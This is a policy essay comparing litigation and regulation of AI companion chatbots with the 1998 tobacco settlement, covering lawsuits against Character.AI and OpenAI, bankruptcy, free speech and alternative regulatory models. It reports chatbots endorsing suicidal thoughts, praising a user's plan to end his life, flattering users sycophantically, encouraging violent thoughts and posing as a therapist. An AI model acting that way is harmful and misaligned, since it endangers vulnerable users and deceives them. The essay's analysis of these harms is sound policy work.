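After US states settled their lawsuits against the largest tobacco companies in 1998, smoking fell mainly because the companies raised cigarette prices to pay for the settlement. Lawsuits against chatbot companies are more likely to work by forcing changes to the product. But plaintiffs have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, small companies may be unable to pay, and the First Amendment may protect some of the behaviour that states want to ban.

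### What the 1998 tobacco settlement changed

For about 40 years, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost. The companies argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them. In the 1990s, states began suing to recover their own costs, mainly what they had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies' old defence worked less well against the states, because the states had not chosen to take those risks.

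In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The other four states settled separately. The companies promised the 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and further payments for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. Each company's annual payment depends mostly on how many cigarettes it sells now, regardless of the harm it did in the past, so the payments work like a tax. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer pointed this out in 1998 about an earlier version of the deal.

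On the day of the settlement, the two biggest companies announced a wholesale price increase of 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the average retail price. With a price elasticity of −0.4, sales should fall by about 8%. Americans smoked roughly 435 billion cigarettes in 1999, 6% fewer than the year before, though smoking was already declining slowly. The companies later won some customers back with discounts. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, and most of the 2003 total went to price cuts.

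The agreement also banned billboards, cartoon characters such as Joe Camel and most branded merchandise. It closed the industry's main lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, stopped the companies from opposing certain state bills on youth smoking, and required them to publish millions of internal documents from the lawsuits. Researchers still use these documents, which revealed, for example, why the companies paid for youth education.

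The price rise reduced smoking regardless of how the states spent the settlement money. The US Government Accountability Office (2007) found that between 2000 and 2005 states put 30% into health care, 23% into covering budget shortfalls and only 3.5% into tobacco control. A separate fund from the settlement paid for the "truth" campaign.

Some states also borrowed against future payments, which gave them a stake in cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states, and attorneys general from dozens of states asked for a smaller bond.

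### Suing over the design

Under product-liability law, a company can be responsible for a dangerous design even if it made every item exactly as intended. California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, considering the safer alternatives. A plaintiff has to show that the company was careless to win a negligence claim, but not a strict-liability claim.

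Social media companies have an extra defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects them from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore sue over features such as autoplay and notifications, which they say would keep a teenager watching regardless of what the videos showed.

This argument won its first jury trial in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. According to the Daily Journal, jurors voted 10 to 2 that Meta and Google had been negligent. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million to punish the companies.

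In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her finding that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, so a higher court may still reject the theory that design features can cause harm regardless of content (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In November, another Los Angeles case ended without a trial after Snap, the last defendant, settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

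A $6 million verdict is trivial for Meta and Google, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Two thousand verdicts of that size would cost $12 billion.

Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay at least that much to settle separate claims by 52 state and territorial attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta admitted no wrongdoing but will limit teenagers' daily and late-night use, hide like counts from them by default and give an independent auditor access to its data. The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. The auditor's reports will apparently be confidential, so the public may learn less from this settlement than from the tobacco settlement.

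Tobacco companies' payments fall when people smoke less, but Meta owes its $12 billion even if teenagers halve their time on Instagram. The payment gives Meta no reason to reduce use, so any benefit will have to come from the design changes or from how the states use the money.

Meta will owe about $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. The tobacco settlement raised the same problem, since companies outside it could sell cheaper cigarettes. States responded with laws that made those companies set money aside for every cigarette they sold, in case the states later sued them.

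### The cases against chatbot companies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties later announced an agreement in principle to settle, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, so no jury will decide in this case whether the design was defective.

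Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their claim that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. This kind of design claim is promising because it identifies a safer alternative the company already had. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him towards help more than 100 times.

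In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, be coordinated so that one judge can handle the questions they share. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four more individual cases in October and expect them to join the rest.

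Design claims are harder to separate from content for chatbots than for social media. Autoplay works the same way whatever video comes next, but sycophancy consists of what the chatbot says. The design claims easiest to separate from content may therefore be those about features around the conversation, such as notifications or the lack of a way to end a chat when a user is in danger. However, Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot company, because its own model generated the replies.

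States have also started suing OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states' main accusation is that OpenAI described harmful products as safe. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. A state suing over deception generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

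### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

In most civil cases, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the injury. California juries ask whether that conduct was a "substantial factor", which can be one cause among several. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let K.G.M. argue that features encouraging compulsive use had harmed her, but Meta could still argue that the content she saw was to blame. Causation will probably come up again on appeal. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* mentions the argument that her earlier trauma makes the cause unclear.

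Lawyers in cases about cigarettes or toxic chemicals can use population studies. If a product multiplies the risk of a disease by R, it accounts for roughly (R − 1)/R of the cases among people who use it. Smokers in the studies behind the 1964 Surgeon General's report had about ten times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so smoking explained about nine tenths of their cases. When R is 2, the share is half, so a plaintiff relying only on statistics needs an R above 2 to show that the product probably caused the illness. Nobody has estimated R for suicide among chatbot users.

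Families suing chatbot companies can use chat transcripts as evidence, which has no equivalent in cigarette lawsuits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT replied with praise and a farewell. A jury could decide that such a reply was a substantial factor in a death without seeing any population study. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, for which nobody else is liable unless they could have foreseen it. That defence is weaker when the person told the company's chatbot about the plan.

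Transcripts are weaker evidence of harm that builds up slowly. Someone who becomes lonelier over two years can rarely point to one message that caused it, and the average effects in research trials are too small to show that the chatbot was responsible. Lawsuits are therefore likely to do more to improve how chatbots handle crises than to make them less engaging in ordinary use.

### When the company has no money

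Even a plaintiff with a strong case may collect little from a small company. Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company while it sells its assets and works out what it can pay. Lenders with a claim on particular assets get paid first, and people with injury claims usually come well behind them. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling Character.AI's assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer could then run the same app without liability for past harm.

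*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform in the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled hearings on the sale for 3 and 4 December. The two bids total about $52 million, which would cover fewer than nine awards the size of K.G.M.'s, even if no other creditor were paid.

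Much of Character.AI's value had already left the company in 2024, when Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the startup's technology and hire its founders. So it made sense for Garcia to sue Google too, but not every AI companion company will have a rich partner to sue.

A bankrupt chatbot company can also sell its users' private data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a notice from 40 attorneys general about a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester complete privacy. Jones wanted the sale paused until the court knew whether the company had a right to the data behind its models. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

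Legislators could reduce the first problem by requiring companion companies to carry liability insurance or set money aside, as states did with small cigarette makers. Insurers would presumably charge more for riskier designs, which would give companies a reason to improve them before anyone got hurt. The cost would be hardest on new companies, including those with safer products. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, because researchers can't yet estimate the risk.

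### Should companies help write the rules?

Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention, which does not bind the United States, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary, and in public where possible. They should also refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, and avoid hiring or appointing people with a conflict of interest. The guidelines are based on the view that the industry has a "fundamental and irreconcilable" conflict with public health, since a company that sells cigarettes loses money whenever people quit.

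AI companies are closely involved in writing the rules for chatbots. OpenAI supported California's 2026 law on companions for minors, while industry groups opposed a stricter earlier bill. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. When Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's chatbot law, ran for Congress, the fund campaigned against him because of an earlier AI safety bill he had written.

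A company's support doesn't prove that a law is weak. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco and banned most flavoured cigarettes. But rivals nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on marketing protect the best-known brand. California's law could similarly suit OpenAI, which can afford audits and age checks more easily than a small competitor can, but the law may still be worth having.

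Legislators have more reason to listen to AI companies than they had to listen to tobacco companies. A chatbot can be useful and made safer, so the companies' interests can be reconciled with public health. The companies also know things that legislators don't, such as which safeguards fail in long conversations.

Governments can still get this knowledge without letting companies choose the rules. They could require companies to share usage data, ask for technical comments in writing, and publish those comments and a record of every meeting. They could also bar anyone with company funding from evaluating whether a law worked. These are the most useful parts of Article 5.3 for AI, and governments can adopt them without treating every chatbot company as an enemy of public health.

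### What the US Constitution allows

#### Compelled warnings

Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a government can usually make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Courts have still blocked picture warnings on cigarettes. Congress ordered the warnings in 2009, and an appeals court rejected the first set in 2012. Another court upheld a new set in 2024, but a Texas judge paused it in January 2025 because the Food and Drug Administration had written 11 warnings instead of the nine Congress had specified.

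A notice that a chatbot is an AI should pass this test easily, but this kind of notice also seems to do the least for users. Courts are more likely to strike down a warning that companions damage mental health, because trials have found no such effect on the average user.

#### Advertising

A state may restrict truthful advertising for a legal product only if the restriction directly serves an important purpose and is no broader than necessary. In 2001 the Supreme Court used this test, known as *Central Hudson*, to strike down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. A general ban on advertising AI companions to adults would face the same difficulty. Misleading advertisements have no such protection, which helps the states suing OpenAI over its safety claims.

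An underrated advantage of lawsuits is that companies can agree in a settlement to give up speech that a state could not forbid. The 1998 tobacco settlement removed billboards across the country this way. A chatbot company could likewise agree to limits on advertising or flattery, and a court might never have to decide whether a law could impose them.

#### Chatbot replies

Judges have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. At an early stage of Garcia's case, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech. Companies argue that people have a right to receive information even if a machine wrote it, and that developers shape a chatbot's character much as a game studio writes dialogue. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors on First Amendment grounds. Opponents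 argue that the First Amendment protects human expression, and that no human chose or even knew the words of a particular reply.

If replies do count as speech, New York's ban on flattering minors is at risk of being struck down because it targets particular messages, and courts rarely uphold laws that do so. Limits on hours or notifications apply whatever the chatbot says, so they should face an easier test. There are signs that courts will accept such rules. In its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to pause a state law on "addictive features" of social media for minors. Judge Kuhl also rejected Meta and Google's First Amendment argument against the K.G.M. verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, though that question could return on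 appeal.

Age checks have had a better chance of surviving a court challenge since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. But the decision concerned material that minors have no right to see, and most conversations with companions don't include such material. A court could accept an age check for erotic roleplay and reject one for friendly conversation.

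### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a national law to replace them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and states including California and New York have kept legislating.

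The order said the national law should not override state child-safety rules. If Congress followed that plan, most protections for minors would stay in force, but rules that also cover adults, such as New York's reminders, might not.

Cigarette makers benefited for decades from preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The 1965 law that required a weak warning on packs also prevented states from requiring stronger ones, and a 1969 law stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 law also blocked many lawsuits accusing the companies of failing to warn smokers. A federal chatbot law that required only a reminder every few hours could do similar damage if it replaced stricter state laws and gave companies a defence in court.

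## Is tobacco the right comparison?

Tobacco policy is useful for predicting how companies and customers will respond to rules, but it is a poor guide to what rules for AI companions should try to achieve. Almost everyone who smokes less is better off, whereas some people who use companions less could be worse off, and suddenly losing a companion can cause distress. Gambling policy may be a better comparison, because it tries to protect a minority of heavy users while leaving most people alone.

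### What has to match

The argument from tobacco is that a policy worked because cigarettes have certain features, so it should also work on other products that share them. A difference between the products weakens the argument only if it involves one of those features. Chatbots don't cause cancer, for example, but that doesn't affect whether a higher price would reduce their use.

It does affect whether reducing their use would do any good, which a government would have to establish separately.

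| Feature of cigarettes | What it allowed | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Every brand is harmful | The same rules for the whole market | Products behave very differently |
| No level is safe | Aiming for as little smoking as possible | Light use did little average harm in trials |
| The dose is easy to count | Linking disease to the amount smoked | Minutes are easy to count but predict harm poorly |
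| Smokers pay by the pack | Taxes that make each cigarette cost more | Another conversation usually costs the user nothing |
| The product changes slowly | Evidence that stays valid for decades | A company can change its chatbot overnight |
| Smoke harms bystanders | Smoking bans in shared places | Harm to other people is indirect |

Smoking has no safe level, which is especially important to the comparison. Allan Hackshaw and colleagues (2018) found that smoking one cigarette a day carries about half the extra risk of heart disease and stroke that smoking 20 does. Governments therefore have good reason to urge smokers to quit completely. Nobody has shown a similar pattern for light chatbot use, such as ten minutes a day.

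Policy relies on old evidence, which is more useful when the product changes slowly. Studies of smokers from the 1950s still help regulators today, but JCOTS warns that the same chatbot can behave very differently two years later. A company might replace its model several times before a five-year study of teenagers ends.

Companions can harm people who never use them, such as someone whose friend refuses to apologize because a chatbot took the friend's side. JCOTS also describes a study of chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers chose extreme cases, so we can infer little from them about ordinary users. A rule about where people may use chatbots would not prevent either kind of harm.

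In *The “Big” Blueprint*, a paper on social media, Stanford student Moses accepts the tobacco model only in part. Moses would keep age limits, restrictions on advertising to young people, warnings and public education, and would also rely on lawsuits until a new regulator exists. But Moses rejects copying tobacco law wholesale, because social media has real benefits, its harms are more varied, and researchers have not linked it to disease the way they linked smoking to cancer.

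All of those reasons also apply to companions. The list of measures is less convincing. It omits taxes, which have the best record against smoking, and includes warnings, which did little in experiments with chatbots. A more useful idea is to copy the specialist tobacco centre that the 2009 law created within the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because such a regulator could revise its rules as chatbots change. JCOTS notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to do this.

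### Is heavy use an addiction?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, rejects the comparison most strongly. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that "addiction" is not a scientifically accurate word for chatbot use. It adds that tobacco and alcohol harm children regardless of brand because they contain the same dangerous chemicals, while chatbots differ from one another. ITIF therefore opposes time limits, warning labels and bans for minors.

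In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) take the opposite view. They use the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's definition, under which a person is addicted if they repeatedly fail to control a behaviour and continue it despite serious harm. This definition doesn't require a chemical. Psychiatrists already recognize gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder.

Chalkidis and Søgaard concede that AI addiction is not a formal diagnosis and that nobody has good data on how common it is. Most of the studies they cite are surveys in which people describe their own habits. One surveyed 529 members of Chinese online communities and found that emotional attachment predicted signs of addiction better than how absorbed people became while using AI. But it can't show whether attachment caused the addiction.

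ITIF is right that the evidence is much weaker than for cigarettes. But the differences between chatbots are a reason to regulate the worst designs rather than leave them all alone. ITIF also objects to random rewards and daily log-in bonuses that take advantage of children, and wants parents to be able to restrict them, so the disagreement is partly about who should decide. Parental controls suit families who want different things, but they don't help a child whose parents never set them up.

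ITIF also defends sycophancy on the grounds that users prefer it. That preference shows that users would miss sycophancy, but not that it is good for them, just as smokers' preference for cigarettes with nicotine doesn't show that nicotine is good for smokers. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues that ITIF relies on, sycophantic replies also made people less willing to repair their relationships.

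### Some users are better off with a companion

Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2004) found that about 90% of smokers in the United States, Canada, the UK and Australia would not start if they could live their lives again. This regret makes it easier to justify restricting what adults can buy. Asking users of AI companions the same question would show how far the argument applies to them.

Some users of AI companions would probably say they were glad they started. JCOTS reports that in Common Sense Media's survey, nearly 40% of teenagers who used companions said they had practised social skills with AI and then applied them in real life. They may be overestimating the benefit, but few smokers would claim a similar benefit from cigarettes.

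If companions benefit some users, a policy should aim to reduce harmful use rather than all use. Suppose a companion raises the wellbeing of 95 users by one point each and lowers that of five others by ten points each, a net gain of 45 points. A tax that made ten of these 100 people stop at random would reduce the expected gain to about 40 points. A measure that led only the five harmed users to stop would raise it to 95.

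If the five lost 30 points each, the total would be a loss of 55 points, and the random reduction would help. Researchers don't yet know which case is closer to the truth. Until they do, measures aimed at the people or features involved in serious harm are safer than those that reduce all use equally.

### What happens when people lose a companion

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company changes or withdraws a companion. It identifies 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven involved the loss of a whole service, a character or a model. Others limited how long people could talk or what they could talk about. Half had a safety or regulatory reason, which included app store rules and copyright claims as well as laws.

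For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues analyzed 7.1 million posts and comments on Reddit forums for the affected products. They used software to detect signs of distress and compared the two weeks after each event with the 90 days before it. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other changes over the same period.

| Sign of distress | Immediate change in odds after an average event | 95% interval |
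|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | 0.3% to 21% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to 25% |
| Stress | +5.8% | 0.2% to 12% |

The effect was worse when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. The odds of suicidal expression then rose by 46% more than after other changes, but there were so few events that the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 91%. When the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations, the odds of loneliness rose by 49% more.

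Stress seems to have fallen by about 0.4% a day, which would almost cancel the initial rise within two weeks. The estimate is uncertain, and the study ended after two weeks, so it can't show how users felt months later.

These figures describe what people wrote, not diagnoses or suicide attempts. The software looks for words and short phrases, so it might count some posts mourning a lost companion as suicidal thoughts. The most attached users are the most likely to post. Do and colleagues included most changes only if users had publicly complained, so the average update probably causes less distress than these did.

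Still, the study is a good reason not to withdraw companions carelessly. Quitting smoking is unpleasant too, but Gemma Taylor and colleagues (2014) combined 26 studies and found that people who quit became less anxious and depressed than those who continued. We have no comparable evidence for people who lose a companion they love. Loneliness fell slightly in the experiment where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, but those people had volunteered and mostly used ChatGPT for things other than companionship.

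A law that required advance notice could also require companies to let users save their conversations and to keep the old model available for a while. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's feelings of loss when an AI interaction ended, but in their own data, advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction.

Distress over losing a companion can also be a reason to act early. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) points out that the longer governments wait, the more people will become attached. One compromise would be to apply restrictions to new users first and give existing users longer to adjust.

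### Where does a companion end and a chatbot begin?

AI companions are harder to define in law than cigarettes, which a tax inspector can recognize by sight. A law on companions has to specify which chatbots it covers, including whether general-purpose ones count.

In 2026, Virginia's legislature sent two bills covering different sets of chatbots to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study. House Bill 635 covered chatbots that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Senate Bill 796 covered almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, but only if its operator had at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide.

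Both definitions have problems. ChatGPT can remember conversations, ask questions and discuss personal matters, so even the narrower House definition might cover it. A company might also escape the House bill by removing its chatbot's memory, perhaps without losing much engagement. The Senate bill would leave out small companion apps, some of which may have the weakest safeguards.

JCOTS concluded that there is no meaningful policy distinction between companions and other chatbots that people use for company. It reasoned that the risks come from language models and design features that both share. It cites a British survey in which 79% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, and the favourite was ChatGPT, at 78%.

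But JCOTS also describes evidence that dedicated companion apps are more dangerous than general-purpose chatbots. In a 2025 study, researchers presented 25 chatbots with simulated teenage emergencies, such as suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion apps. General-purpose chatbots also referred the user to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion apps.

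These findings are compatible, because a product can be riskier per conversation but account for few conversations. Suppose companion apps handle 5% of teenagers' crisis conversations and respond badly to 78% of them, while general-purpose chatbots handle the other 95% and respond badly to 20%. General-purpose chatbots would then produce 83% of the bad responses. If companion apps instead handled 20% of the conversations, each group would produce about half.

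Existing laws differ in which products they cover. According to JCOTS, California's SB 243 exempts smart speakers and video games, and many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes like these. ITIF, by contrast, wants clearer exemptions, because a shop's customer service bot is unlikely to make anyone emotionally dependent. It praises the CHAT Act 2.0, a US Senate bill from July 2026 that sorts chatbots into tiers.

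Tiered rules make sense for customer service chatbots. They would work less well if they followed ITIF's reasoning, which suggests a lighter tier for ChatGPT and Gemini because their makers didn't design them as companions.

JCOTS offers a better solution, which is to regulate settings instead of products. Like Joshi and colleagues, it would leave intimate features off until the user turns them on, and it would require an account to do so. The rule would apply equally to ChatGPT and Replika. Regulators would no longer have to define a companion, though they would still have to define simulated empathy.

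### Would enforcement mean reading private conversations?

An inspector can check a pack of cigarettes without learning anything about the smoker, but much of the evidence about how a chatbot treats a user is in private conversations.

Virginia's Senate bill would have required operators to detect when a user was becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk. It would also have required them to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis.

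Software that screens for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million users are dependent, and the software classifies 90% of dependent users and 90% of the others correctly. It would flag 9,000 dependent users and 99,000 others, so 11 out of 12 flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a suggestion to take a break. But if a flag could send emergency services to someone's home, users might stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

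Sharing conversations with parents creates a different risk. ITIF objects that the CHATBOT Act, another US Senate bill, would have companies collect logs of children's chats. Many parents would use these logs to keep a child safe, but the logs could also reveal questions about being gay or trouble at home that a teenager might have asked a chatbot because it was unsafe to ask a parent.

Rules about what a chatbot does are easier to enforce without invading users' privacy than rules about a user's state of mind, because a regulator can check the chatbot's behavior with test accounts. Rules specifically for dependent users require identifying those users first, so a person or a program has to examine their conversations or patterns of use.

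### Would another model fit better?

#### Alcohol

Many people drink without becoming dependent, and policymakers accept that most of them will keep drinking. In many places, a bar may not serve someone who is obviously drunk, so the seller has to pay attention to the customer's condition. An equivalent rule would require AI companions to respond differently to a user in crisis.

Alcoholic drinks are also easier to define than AI companions because their strength can be measured. The United States generally regulates a drink as alcoholic once it contains 0.5% alcohol, but there is no similar scale for companionship.

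#### Gambling

Gambling resembles AI companionship in several ways. It can become compulsive without involving a drug, and most people who gamble come to little harm. Online gambling companies can see every bet, much as chatbot companies can see every message. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the British gambling industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so.

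Britain requires licensed online gambling companies to watch for signs of harm and to join GAMSTOP, a free service that lets people block themselves from all these companies at once. It also regulates the most intense products. In 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on one type of betting machine from £100 to £2.

A similar service for companions could let someone turn off romantic and emotional features in every chatbot with one request and still get help with work. The service would not stop anyone from using an unregulated site, and companies would need a way to recognize the same person across chatbots. Warning signs are also harder to define than in gambling, where a company can at least see how much money a customer is losing.

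#### Medicines and medical devices

Bernstein proposes treating companions more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has adequate safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't replace human relationships. A regulator could recall products already on sale. Today, American regulators generally treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would have them look at a product's actual effect on health instead.

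Recalls suit software because it can be updated remotely, as car makers already do for some recalls. The threat of a compulsory recall also leads companies to act voluntarily. And a common standard would let a company make its companion less engaging without losing users to more engaging rivals.

Bernstein argues that proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company could redesign its product and offer it to minors again. This is only partly true of the GUARD Act. The company would have to make its chatbot stop acting as a companion, and proving that the companion was safe would not be enough.

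Pre-market approval would be harder to apply than recall because a chatbot may change every month, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. The FDA can partly address this for medical AI by approving a plan for future changes in advance. But proving that a companion doesn't displace friendships could take years, and small companies might not be able to afford the trials. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, so they might approve a companion that reliably relieved loneliness even if it made a few people dependent.

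Bernstein relies heavily on the dangers of loneliness and cites the US Surgeon General's comparison of weak social connection with smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That comparison supports regulating AI companions only if the companions make people lonelier, and the trials have not established that they do.

#### Social media

Social media is the product most similar to AI companions, but most laws on it are too new to show what works. JCOTS draws lessons mainly from the delay in regulating it. Companies' voluntary promises did little, researchers could not settle the question of harm quickly enough to guide policy, and companies kept the most useful data to themselves.

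The research on social media is still disputed. JCOTS cites a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies, which found a small negative link with teenagers' wellbeing but judged most of the research poor. The review's author and colleagues later told the UK government that severe harm to individual children still justified a policy response. JCOTS takes the same view of chatbots. It recommends crisis protocols for all users now, along with risk assessments and incident reports that would let legislators review a law after a year.
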